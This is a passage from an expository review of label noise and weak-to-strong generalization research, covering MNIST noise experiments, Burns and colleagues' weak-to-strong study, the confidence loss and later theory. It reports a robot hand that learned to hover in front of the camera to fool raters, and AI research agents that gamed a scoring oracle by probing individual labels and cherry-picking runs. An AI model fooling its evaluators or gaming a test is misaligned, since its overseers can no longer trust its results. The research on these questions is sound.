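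A defender of item 20 answered that the experiment supports Yudkowsky. The researchers had kept the correct label at least as common as any other. When the most common wrong label was as common as the correct one, accuracy dropped from nearly 90 per cent to about 50. The defender read item 20 as including cases where raters choose a wrong answer more often than any other, and said the network would learn that wrong answer in those cases.

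Accuracy should drop to 50 per cent when two labels are equally common, because the network can do no better than guess between them. The experiment stopped there, and nobody trained a network on digits whose most common label was wrong, so the defender's prediction goes beyond the data. The prediction is still safe, because training pushes the network's probabilities towards the label frequencies. But "confirms" was too strong a word for it, and the defender also granted that the experiment was not very relevant either way.

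The critic then pointed out that a network's outputs have no meaning of their own. The labels alone determine which of an untrained digit classifier's ten outputs stands for which digit. If most images of a 1 carry the label "7", a network that answers "7" has learned the naming convention it was given. This is a fair point about MNIST, and it makes the experiment a poor test of either view. The objection is weaker when raters mislabel only some 1s, because the correctly labelled images still establish what the outputs mean. It is also weaker for a pretrained language model, which has learned a good deal about how people use the word "wrong" before it sees any moral labels.

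The critic's main argument was that mislabelling a digit often, but less than half the time, is itself a regular, easily described error. If networks copied such errors, accuracy should have fallen steadily as the errors became more frequent, but it hardly fell until the highest error rates. The defender replied that the researchers had scored only the network's top answer. A network can learn how often 1s are labelled "7" without losing any accuracy until "7" becomes its most probable answer.

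The defender is right about the scoring, which matters in practice. If a developer drew answers at random from the probabilities of an ideal network trained on 20 evenly spread noisy labels per clean one, only one answer in seven would be correct. But a narrower version of the critic's argument still holds, because a predictable error that most raters avoid leaves the top answer correct. For a classifier of this kind, item 20 therefore matters most where the wrong label is also the most common one.

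The critic also objected that accuracy fell sooner than the defender's account predicts. On ImageNet, it declined as noise increased, even though the correct label remained the most common one throughout. On the defender's account, top-five accuracy should have stayed flat. The critic mistakenly described correct labels as a strict majority in that experiment. With five random labels per clean one, they make up only about 17 per cent. The objection still stands, because correct labels are some 200 times as common as any particular wrong label.

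A commenter suggested that the network may have had too little data to learn to ignore the noise, and asked whether the noisy labels had reduced the number of clean ones, which they had not. The suggestion fits the infinite-batch simulation, in which accuracy stayed level once chance variation was removed. The defender's account describes the result a network approaches with ample data, and a finite training run falls short of it. The simulation used a small network on MNIST, so applying its result to ImageNet takes some extrapolation. On balance, the defender explained the experiment better, but the experiment cannot show how often the most common answer among human raters is wrong.

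### When networks memorize the wrong labels

A network can also memorise its labels one at a time. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* recounts experiments in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with entirely random labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, and training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. One network trained on a randomly labelled ImageNet gave the assigned label for 95.2 per cent of the training images. By varying the proportion of wrong labels, the researchers could produce networks whose accuracy on new images ranged from good to chance level.

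These results seem hard to reconcile with networks that still learn the right labels when there are 100 random labels for every clean one. Part of the explanation might be that Rolnick's team reused the same images for the noisy labels. One picture of a 7 could appear once with the label "7" and a hundred more times with labels drawn at random. A network that receives only the picture cannot fit contradictory labels for it, so at best it can match their frequencies. If that were the whole explanation, the result would not apply to a dataset with one label per moral story.

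The team used MNIST to test whether repeated images explain the robustness. They took 2,500 clean labels and added noisy ones, either on the same 2,500 images or on other images that each appeared only once. The networks trained on these two sets performed almost identically, so repetition does not explain the robustness, at least in that experiment. Memorization is still a danger for a network trained until it fits every label, such as the one that learned to call some cats objects.

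Networks take longer to learn random labels, which gives some reason to think that stopping early helps. Correct labels share a pattern, so a network can learn from many of them at once, but it has to learn each random mistake separately. Predictable errors also share a pattern. If raters regularly excuse lies told by charming people, a network can learn that rule from many stories together, much as it learns that lying is usually wrong. Stopping early should then remove fewer of the teachers' errors.

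### Mistakes that people make on their own

CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 in which the label errors were made by people, not inserted by experimenters. Three paid online workers relabelled each training photograph. A single worker's label is wrong about 17.7 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of the three is wrong about 9 per cent of the time. The vote can be wrong only if at least two workers are wrong. If their errors were independent, that would happen on only about 8.3 per cent of photographs. The vote is wrong more often than that, so the workers evidently tend to mislabel the same photographs.

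A noisier version of the dataset uses a wrong label for every photograph that any of the three workers mislabelled. About 40 per cent of its labels are wrong, more than twice a typical worker's error rate. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues trained their linear classifier on this kind of data. In CIFAR-100N, which has a hundred finer categories, workers were wrong about 40 per cent of the time even without selecting for wrong labels. Error rates depend a good deal on how hard the distinctions are, and many moral distinctions are harder than telling a cat from a truck.

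Real collections also contain images that belong to none of the categories. Rolnick's team imitated this by adding randomly labelled photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with other categories, to CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped only about half as much as when the mislabelled photographs came from CIFAR-10 itself. Randomly labelled images of visual static did no noticeable harm. The damage from a wrong label therefore depends partly on how closely the labelled example resembles the cases the network must later classify. A wrong moral label on a story about space piracy may have little effect on a model's judgments about office gossip.

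Zhu, Shen and colleagues, in *Weaker Than You Think*, re-examined training methods designed to resist noisy labels and found that earlier work had significantly overestimated their benefits. The methods succeeded largely because researchers had used some clean examples to choose among versions of a model. Training directly on those examples made better use of them and removed most of the methods' advantage. The digit experiments similarly relied on correct labels. The team that ran them tried several learning rates at each noise level and kept the one that performed best, and they noted that evaluation still requires test sets checked by experts.

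Preference data, in which people choose the better of two outputs, can contain errors that nearly all raters share. In 2017 Amodei and colleagues described using reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People compared clips of the hand's behaviour, and it learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to them. The raters' mistake was predictable from the camera angle, and more raters watching from the same angle would probably have made it too.

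Another difference from the digit experiments is that the hand's training searched for movements that earned high scores, and so found the cases that people misjudged, whereas a digit classifier takes the images it is given. The hand also learned from scratch, without the pretraining that gives a language model other information about what people want. One participant in the dispute over item 20 had heard that larger language models exploit their raters' mistakes more than smaller ones do. The participant gave no measurement when asked for details, so the claim is weak evidence about preference data for language models.

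## Experiments in which weak models train strong ones

A random process chose the wrong labels in the digit experiments, but when a small language model supplies the labels, its mistakes depend on the question. For example, it might misread most sentences that contain a double negative. Because it is the only labeller, the most common label on those sentences would be wrong, and a learner with unlimited data should copy the mistake. If a larger model trained on such labels still becomes more accurate than the small one, errors cancelling out can explain only part of the gain.

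Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether this happens. They worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike was one of them.

### The design

For each task, the team started with a dataset that had reference labels and split it in half.

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the first half, using the reference labels. This model was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled the second half.
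3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels. The student never received the reference labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on reference labels, to find the strong ceiling.
5. They scored all three models on new cases against the reference labels.

All the language models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the results is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

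The experiments used three kinds of task. The first consisted of 22 language datasets on subjects such as reading comprehension and school science, including four on ethics. The team turned them all into yes/no questions and balanced the answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The supervisor labelled each of these questions with a probability, such as 0.7 for "yes". In the chess task, a model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the reward-modelling task, it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred.

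### Measuring the gap

The team's main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

A PGR of zero means the student did only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 100 per cent means it did as well as if it had trained on the reference labels. The PGR is negative if the student did worse than its supervisor.

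A side experiment with photographs shows how the PGR is calculated. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which labelled 40,000 pictures from ImageNet. The student was a much stronger network that had learned from images without labels. The team left that network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its features. On 10,000 other pictures, the supervisor scored 56.6 per cent, the student 64.2 per cent and the ceiling 74.9 per cent. The PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6/18.3, or 41.5 per cent. The student made about a sixth fewer mistakes than its supervisor.

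A student can have a higher PGR than another and still make more mistakes. A second student, weaker than the first, reached 60.7 per cent on the same pictures, but its PGR was higher, at about 58 per cent, because its ceiling was only 63.7 per cent. PGR also becomes unreliable when the supervisor is nearly as accurate as the ceiling. If only two points separate them, a one-point fluctuation in the student's score changes the PGR by 50 percentage points.

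### Results by task

Students outscored their supervisors in nearly every combination of task and model size, but the size of the improvement varied a great deal.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the models are close in size | PGR falls | A chain of intermediate models |
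| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change or a slight rise | Extra training on the text of the responses |

On the language questions, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap.

In chess, some students trained by very weak supervisors were worse at the puzzles than the same large model without fine-tuning. The models had already learned from many games by strong players during pretraining, and poor labels apparently made them worse at using what they had learned. Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor, improved the chess results. This helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

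Reward modelling is the task closest to learning human values, and it gave the worst results. Burns and colleagues raised its PGR by 10 to 20 points by first training the student to predict the text of the chatbot responses, without labels showing which ones people preferred. They did not explain why the task was so much harder than the others.

The reference labels in this task were the human raters' preferences, so the poor result reflects how well students recovered human judgments from a small model's distorted version of them, not whether they could improve on those judgments. A student with a PGR of 100 per cent would predict the raters' preferences as well as a model of its size could, including any mistaken ones, and would have scored lower if it had corrected the mistakes.

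The researchers also trained models only on easy cases, all correctly labeled. This resembles a situation in which people judge simple cases well but cannot be trusted on difficult ones. Models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on puzzles in general, but on the hardest ones they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse, than models with no fine-tuning. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well across the full range of difficulty.

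### The confidence loss

To weaken the pull towards the supervisor's mistakes, the team added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far a predicted probability is from its target. The student's own verdict is 1 if its probability for "yes" is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

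The formula is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's verdict. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 that an act is wrong, the student gives 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, because the student's 0.8 is above the threshold and counts as a verdict of 1. Training therefore makes the student slightly more confident. If the student had started at 0.4, its verdict would have been 0 and the target 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

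Once α reaches 0.75, the target for an act that the student classifies as wrong is at least 0.75, even if the supervisor assigns zero probability to the act being wrong. The supervisor's labels must therefore have most of their influence early in training. After that, the loss mainly reinforces the student's existing classifications.

The confidence loss worked well when the student was much larger than its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, and on many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

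The method depends on the student being right when it disagrees with its supervisor. A model the size of GPT-4 will usually be right when it disagrees with a far smaller one about school science. On a moral question, the student may have learned from its pretraining text the same mistake its human teachers make, and the confidence loss would then make it more confident in that mistake.

The threshold is another possible source of error. The researchers set it so that the student answered "yes" to exactly half of each batch, which suited their balanced datasets. For unbalanced datasets, they recommend taking the proportion from the supervisor's predictions. If the supervisor excuses too many acts, a threshold set this way would encourage the student to excuse too many as well. They found that this balancing step made little difference in most of their settings but mattered considerably in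 a few.

The team also tried a loss designed for noisy labels, added random noise to the supervisor's labels and restricted how far the student's weights could change, but none of these improved accuracy. Keeping only the labels in which the supervisor was most confident helped when about 60 per cent of the labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80 per cent were.

### How much students copy

A student can beat its supervisor and still copy many of its mistakes. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A student that copied none of the supervisor's mistakes could agree with it on at most 70 questions. If the student agrees with it on 80 and is right on 78, it must have copied 16 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, corrected the other 14 and made six new ones. With a ceiling of 90 correct answers, the student's PGR would be 40 per cent, but PGR does not measure how many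 mistakes it copied.

The numbers in that example are invented, but Burns and colleagues found the same pattern in all three kinds of task. With ordinary fine-tuning, students had consistently high rates of agreement with their supervisors, and in many cases agreed with them noticeably more often than the supervisors were right.

Students also copied more of the supervisor's mistakes as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. It must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes, since it had not yet seen the same examples repeatedly and so could not have memorized them that way. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points, but identifying that moment requires the reference labels. The team gained only about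 a third as much when it used agreement with the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop. With the confidence loss, students copied fewer mistakes and lost less accuracy late in training.

More surprisingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although the researchers had trained them all to match the supervisor and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. Yudkowsky expects more capable learners to do the opposite.

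This does not refute him, because he was writing about errors that are regular and easy to describe. A small language model often goes wrong because it cannot follow the question, and there may be no simple rule that predicts when. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models struggle to fit the mistakes of smaller ones, at least with limited data. In separate tests with artificial errors, they found that students outperformed their supervisors by less when the supervisors' mistakes were easier to imitate. Whether a larger model would copy more or fewer human moral errors therefore depends on how regular those errors are.

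### What the student had already learned

If the supervisor's labels cannot explain the student's extra accuracy, pretraining is the obvious alternative explanation. Burns and colleagues expected the labels to draw out abilities the large model already had rather than teach it new ones. Their prompting tests support this, since on many of the language tasks the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning on a whole dataset.

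The team also used reference labels to train linear classifiers on the models' internal activations. For the original large models, these classifiers averaged 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for full fine-tuning on reference labels. When the team first fine-tuned the models on the weak supervisors' labels, the classifiers reached 78 per cent, noticeably better than the fine-tuned models' own answers. Training on faulty labels had made the right answers easier to find in the activations, even where the models gave wrong ones, though finding them still required reference labels.

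The researchers named two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the problem of humans supervising a more capable model.

First, a future model may be much better at imitating its supervisors. Pretraining gives large language models much practice in predicting what people will say, but no comparable practice in predicting a small language model's mistakes. A student trained on human verdicts could therefore easily come to behave like the human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues, and larger students might no longer copy their supervisors less than smaller ones do. This difference matters a great deal for moral labels, because people's moral opinions, including their prejudices, are among the things pretraining text reveals most fully.

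Second, the pretraining text probably contained human answers to many of the test questions or similar ones. A student that rejected a small model's answer about photosynthesis could instead use what people had written on the subject. To correct an error that most people make, a model would need an answer that is rare or absent in its pretraining text.

The photograph experiment partly addresses this second concern, because the student had never seen a labelled image before learning from AlexNet and still recovered a substantial part of the gap. But visual categories are unusually easy to discover without labels, because pictures of the same kind of thing, such as cats, look alike. It is much less clear that wrongful acts resemble one another in a way a model could discover without learning how people judge them.

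A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that if the method works by drawing out what the model learned in pretraining, its limit should be roughly the best performance in the pretraining data, which in many fields is the best human performance. The post allows that a network's built-in tendencies might take it somewhat further. Even with such a limit, a model could correct the majority if some people had already written down the better answer. But the supervisor's labels would have to lead the student to that minority's view even though they agree with the majority.

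The post also predicts that a student will learn to mimic its supervisor if the gap between them and the amount of training data grow large enough. The experiments with GPT-4 showed no sign of this on language questions, where PGR rose with the size of the student, but the decline in chess fits the prediction.

### Later experiments

OpenAI released code for the experiments and announced a $10 million grants programme to encourage more of them. Most later work has kept the basic design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it as the usual procedure, with PGR as the measure of success.

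The basic result holds for other models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a smaller open model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, and found consistent gains across 21 language datasets. Its attempts to increase those gains mostly failed. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently, a much weaker result than OpenAI's jump from 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

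Other researchers have tried to remove the supervisor's mistakes before the student learns from them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to read the supervisor's internal activations and estimate whether each of its answers was correct. They then trained students only on the answers with the highest estimates. In one set of tests, a model with 0.6 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion on general-knowledge questions:

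| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 79.4% |
| Student trained on unfiltered labels | 86.0% |
| Student trained on filtered labels | 87.1% |
| Student trained on reference labels | 87.0% |

With filtering, the student did as well as one trained on reference labels. The table also shows a weakness in PGR. Before any training, the large model already outscored its supervisor by almost 27 points, which would be a PGR of 78 per cent. Training on the unfiltered labels would raise it to 97 per cent. When a student starts so far ahead, its final lead over the supervisor is a poor measure of what it learned from the labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score, so their recovery figures are not comparable with PGR. On their measure, unfiltered labels recovered about 87 per cent of the improvement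 that reference labels gave. Still, a supervisor that was right only about half the time improved even a student that was already right almost four times in five.

In chess, filtered labels from the same small model produced a 14-billion-parameter student that solved 44.1 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 39.9 per cent for a student trained on the reference labels. This was partly because some reference labels were not the best moves. When the filter kept a move that the dataset counted as wrong, a strong chess program often rated it above the dataset's answer, a check that has no equivalent for moral labels. With the same puzzles but the reference moves in place of the small model's, the score fell only to 43.6 per cent, so most of the advantage came from choosing good puzzles.

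Filtering worked better in some settings than in others. With OLMo2, a different family of models, the best chess student reached 41.5 per cent, well short of the 54.5 per cent reached with reference labels. Training the filter also requires examples with known correct answers. The filter transferred well between datasets with the same format, such as two sets of multiple-choice questions, but poorly from multiple-choice questions to chess.

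AI agents did the research that produced the highest PGR in these studies. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve weak-to-strong training. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised a newer Qwen model with four billion, and the task was to judge which of two chatbot responses was better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23 per cent. After another five days, the agents reached 97 per cent.

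One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 93 per cent, made little use of the supervisor's labels. It searched the student's internal activations for a direction that consistently separated better responses from worse ones. The search could not determine which end of the direction meant "better", so the method chose the end that agreed with most of the supervisor's labels. It then gave more weight to labels that matched this internal signal. In a later stage, it rewarded the student for confident answers that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. These checks can expose a supervisor's erratic mistakes, but they would not expose a prejudice that the student applied consistently, whichever response came first.

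The 97 per cent may be too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so could adapt their methods to the test questions. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Some worked out the correct labels for individual questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that the researchers disqualified entries that gamed the test. But repeated scoring can inflate a result even without deliberate cheating, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

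When they did so, the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on computer code. A second method recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made the student worse on code, apparently because it relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much less accurate there. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger commercial model. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels, and the researchers suspect that better questioning would have brought out stronger preferences. These methods, like the confidence loss, need a student that already tends towards the right answer.

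In all of these experiments, the supervisor was another model. Burns and colleagues proposed checking how model supervisors compare with human ones, for example by having eight- or nine-year-olds label the questions for a strong model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues left noisy human labels to future work. Children's science answers would be a convenient test because adults could supply the reference labels. For this question, the most important difference from a small model's answers is that a large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about the mistakes children make.

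## Theory: why a student can exceed its supervisor, and what it keeps

Since 2024, theorists have proposed several explanations of how a student can outperform a single weak supervisor. Most rely on something that stops the student from copying its supervisor exactly, so the benefit depends on which of the supervisor's errors the student does not copy.

### Errors the student cannot express

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves the simplest result. The student predicts a number, such as how wrong an act is on a scale from 0 to 100, and its error is the average squared difference from the true number. Pretraining gives the student a fixed set of features, and fine-tuning only sets the weight of each one, as when developers train just the last layer of a network.

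The theorem makes two assumptions about the functions that the student can learn. The set of functions must be convex, which means that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. The set must also contain the truth. If training then finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels, the result is:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

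The misfit is the average squared distance between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's labels. The student improves on its supervisor by at least this amount.

To see why, picture every possible list of answers as a point in space, with squared distance as the measure of error. The lists that the student can produce form a flat surface, and the truth lies somewhere on it. The supervisor's list is usually a point above the surface. Training moves the student to the point directly below the supervisor, because that is the closest it can get. The supervisor, the student and the truth then form a triangle with a right angle at the student. By Pythagoras's theorem, the supervisor's error is the sum of the misfit and the student's error. (If the convex set has an edge, the angle at the student can be wider than a right angle, and the student then gains more than the misfit.)

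Suppose a supervisor's scoring error has two parts. The first adds 3 points when the person in the story has a foreign-sounding name and subtracts 3 otherwise. The second adds 4 points to some stories and subtracts 4 from the rest, in a pattern unrelated to any of the student's features. The supervisor's average squared error is then 3² + 4² = 25. The student has a feature for foreign-sounding names, so its closest fit to the supervisor's scores includes the name bias but not the second pattern. The misfit is 16, and the student's error is 25 − 16 = 9.

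If the student's features could also match the second pattern, the student would reproduce all the supervisor's scores. The misfit and the gain would both be zero, and the student's error would be 25.

In the first case, the student far outperforms its supervisor but keeps all of the name bias. That bias made up 9/25 of the supervisor's error and makes up all of the student's. A language model can easily detect whether a name sounds foreign, whether a character is rich, or which religion she belongs to. On this account, a prejudice that depends only on such features survives training intact, and a more capable student is no better at removing it. This is a geometric version of Yudkowsky's point about predictable errors.

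Charikar and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial tasks and on real ones, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is or how a teacher would grade an essay. In most tasks, the gain was close to the misfit. When they reversed the roles in the artificial tasks, so that the better network supervised the worse one, the student *lost* about as much accuracy as the misfit. Disagreement with a supervisor is a good sign only when the student has better features, and a larger network does not always have them. When they gave both networks very little pretraining data, the smaller one learned better features and the larger one became, in effect, the weak model.

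### When the truth is out of reach

The reversed experiment violates the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues showed that a small violation weakens their guarantee only a little. If the best function the student can learn has an error of ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to √ε, plus terms that shrink as the number of labels grows.

A large violation can reverse the result. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for students like the one above. The gain equals the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent, minus the part of the truth that it cannot represent. Suppose the student has no feature for whether an owner consented to a borrowing, and the part of the truth it therefore misses has a squared size of 36. The student still drops 16 of the supervisor's squared error of 25, which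 leaves 9, but the missing truth adds 36, for a total of 45. The misfit could be anything from 4 to 100, depending on how the two unrepresentable parts line up, so a developer could not tell from it whether the student had improved.

The same analysis shows why a supervisor's accuracy poorly predicts how useful it is to the student. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A developer who gives the most accurate supervisors the most weight may give almost none to a supervisor whose large mistakes the student would not have kept.

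These results concern squared error on numerical scores. Charikar and colleagues warn that for classification, which includes yes/no verdicts, the kind of disagreement may matter as well as the amount. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to cross-entropy, which covers such verdicts. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by considering averages of k strong models, though this adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

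### Limits from data and training

Developers often adjust all the weights of a large network, which can then express almost any pattern in its supervisor's labels, so something else must prevent exact copying. One candidate is a shortage of data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student with the same capacity as its teacher, trained by the same rule until it can improve no further. With m labelled examples, the student's solution can vary in only m directions, so it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly, but it can still do better than the teacher.

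The student's gain over its teacher can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses simple two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. In the best case the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. For other tasks, or if training stops at a different time, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

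According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a student under such limits filters out the noise left by a weak teacher's limited training and moves towards what that teacher would have learned from unlimited data. The human counterpart would be the verdicts a labeller would give if she never got tired or careless, which would still include her prejudices.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the student's functions form a convex set or include the truth. They imagine training the supervisor many times on different samples of data. Its average error is made up of bias, which is the error of the average supervisor, and variance, which is the scatter of individual supervisors around that average. Suppose an act deserves a score of 60 and three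 supervisors give it 40, 45 and 50. Their average is 45, so the squared bias is 15² = 225 and the variance is about 17. A student that gave the average score would remove the variance but still have a squared error of 225.

A real student learns from one supervisor, so it cannot compute this average. Xu and colleagues proved that the student is certain to improve on its supervisor if its answers match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. In a simple linear example, a very large student comes to meet this condition. If it has 60 labelled cases for every 100 weights in the supervisor, it removes 40 per cent of the variance. With 90 cases it removes only 10 per cent, because more labels let it follow its particular supervisor more closely.

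In the language-model experiments, averaging the labels of several supervisors helped mainly by reducing variance, as the theory predicts. But bias made up much more of the error, and larger students reduced it too. Averaging over supervisors cannot explain the reduction in bias, which presumably came from what the larger models had learned in pretraining.

Xu and colleagues also tested reverse cross-entropy, a loss function that is less sensitive to low confidence in the supervisor's labels. Students trained with it stayed accurate even when the team moved the supervisor's probabilities almost to 50 per cent. This change didn't affect which answer the supervisor rated more likely, so the method can recover a correct answer given with low confidence but doesn't fix a wrong one.

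Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived limits in both directions:

supervisor's error − C√d ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√d

Here d measures the disagreement between student and supervisor, and C is a constant. Training reduces d, which forces the student's error closer to the supervisor's. A student can therefore be much better than its supervisor only if it fits its training labels poorly. A similar pair of limits applies to calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), so a student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor becomes overconfident too.

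Yao and colleagues conclude that developers should choose better supervisors, and in their tests on judging which chatbot responses were harmless, students learned more from larger supervisors. This is compatible with the examples in which equally accurate supervisors produce different students, because the amount of supervisor error sets the middle of the range where the student can end up, and the kind of error determines where in that range it does.

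### Correcting a label from its neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the student's gain over its supervisor to similarities between cases. Their example of a weak supervisor is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule would mislabel a positive review that called it a horrible shame so few people had seen the film.

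A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing more, but one that represents the meaning of sentences will tend to treat paraphrases alike. Some paraphrases of the mislabelled review contain "incredible" and so have the correct label. If the student copied the mistake, it would get those paraphrases wrong too, which would increase its training loss, so it may do better by giving all of them the right answer. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction. In their second mechanism, coverage expansion, the student extends the answer to similar reviews that the rule left unlabelled because they contain neither word.

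Correction requires enough connections between correctly and wrongly labelled cases. Consider all the cases with the same true answer, such as all acts that really are wrong, and suppose that a share α of them, less than half, have the wrong label. The expansion condition concerns sets of correctly labelled cases on which a student gives the right answer and treats neighbours alike. If such a set makes up a share p of the correctly labelled cases, and is not too small, its neighbours must include more than c × p of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, the theorem then gives:

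student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Suppose that 20 per cent of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 20 per cent of them. If c is 0.8, the student's error is at most 0.20 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.16, which is lower than the labels' error of 0.20. If c is zero, the limit is 0.40. This limit follows from arithmetic alone, since the student could copy every wrong label and also be wrong every time it disagrees.

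Lang and colleagues tested the account on real film reviews. For negative reviews they estimated c at 0.85, and the student cut the rule's error rate from 11 to 4 per cent. For positive reviews c was only 0.50 and the rule was wrong on 33 per cent. The student did slightly worse, at 35 per cent. On reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, the student's error rates were 16 per cent for negative reviews and 29 per cent for positive ones. (The student's figures come from the worst of five training runs.)

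The condition fails when a whole region of cases has the wrong label. For example, labellers might mark every injury to members of an excluded group "not wrong". A paraphrase of a story about a beaten servant from that group would then have the same wrong label as the original. No correctly labelled case would have a mislabelled neighbour, so c would be zero. The student could treat neighbours alike, fit every label and repeat the whole prejudice. Coverage expansion would make matters worse, because the student would extend the wrong answer to new, unlabelled stories about the group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives a mathematical analysis of a related problem, in which the supervisor has simply seen few examples of a minority.

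A broader idea of similarity could reconnect the region to the rest. If the student treated two stories as neighbours whenever they differed only in the victim's group, each mislabelled story would have a correctly labelled counterpart. As long as stories about other groups were more common, the student would fit the labels best by condemning the beating in both. But treating those stories alike assumes that group membership makes no moral difference, which is right for ethnicity but wrong for some other categories. For example, the verdict on a story about selling whisky to an adult should change if the buyer is a child. Neither the labels nor the wording of the stories determines which substitutions should leave a verdict unchanged, so the student would have to get that information from pretraining or from its developers.

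Lang and colleagues showed that researchers can estimate expansion from a finite sample, but only if they know which labels are correct. Lang's team had the true ratings for film reviews.

### The right concept, badly demonstrated

A supervisor's labels can also serve as a hint about which of the student's existing abilities to use. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas. Training should make the model use one of these concepts. The supervisor demonstrates that concept, but with mistakes.

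In one of their experiments, the supervisor was Falcon 7B, a small language model told to answer questions like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in pirate language but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The researchers wanted GPT-3.5, a stronger model, to learn the style without the errors. After ordinary fine-tuning on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 talked like a pirate but failed to find rhymes for "instruct", a task it had done easily before.

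The theory predicts such a loss. Let η be the strength with which training holds the student near its original state. If the supervisor is biased, the student's expected error is at least

(1/(1+η))² × supervisor's squared bias + (η/(1+η))² × original model's squared bias

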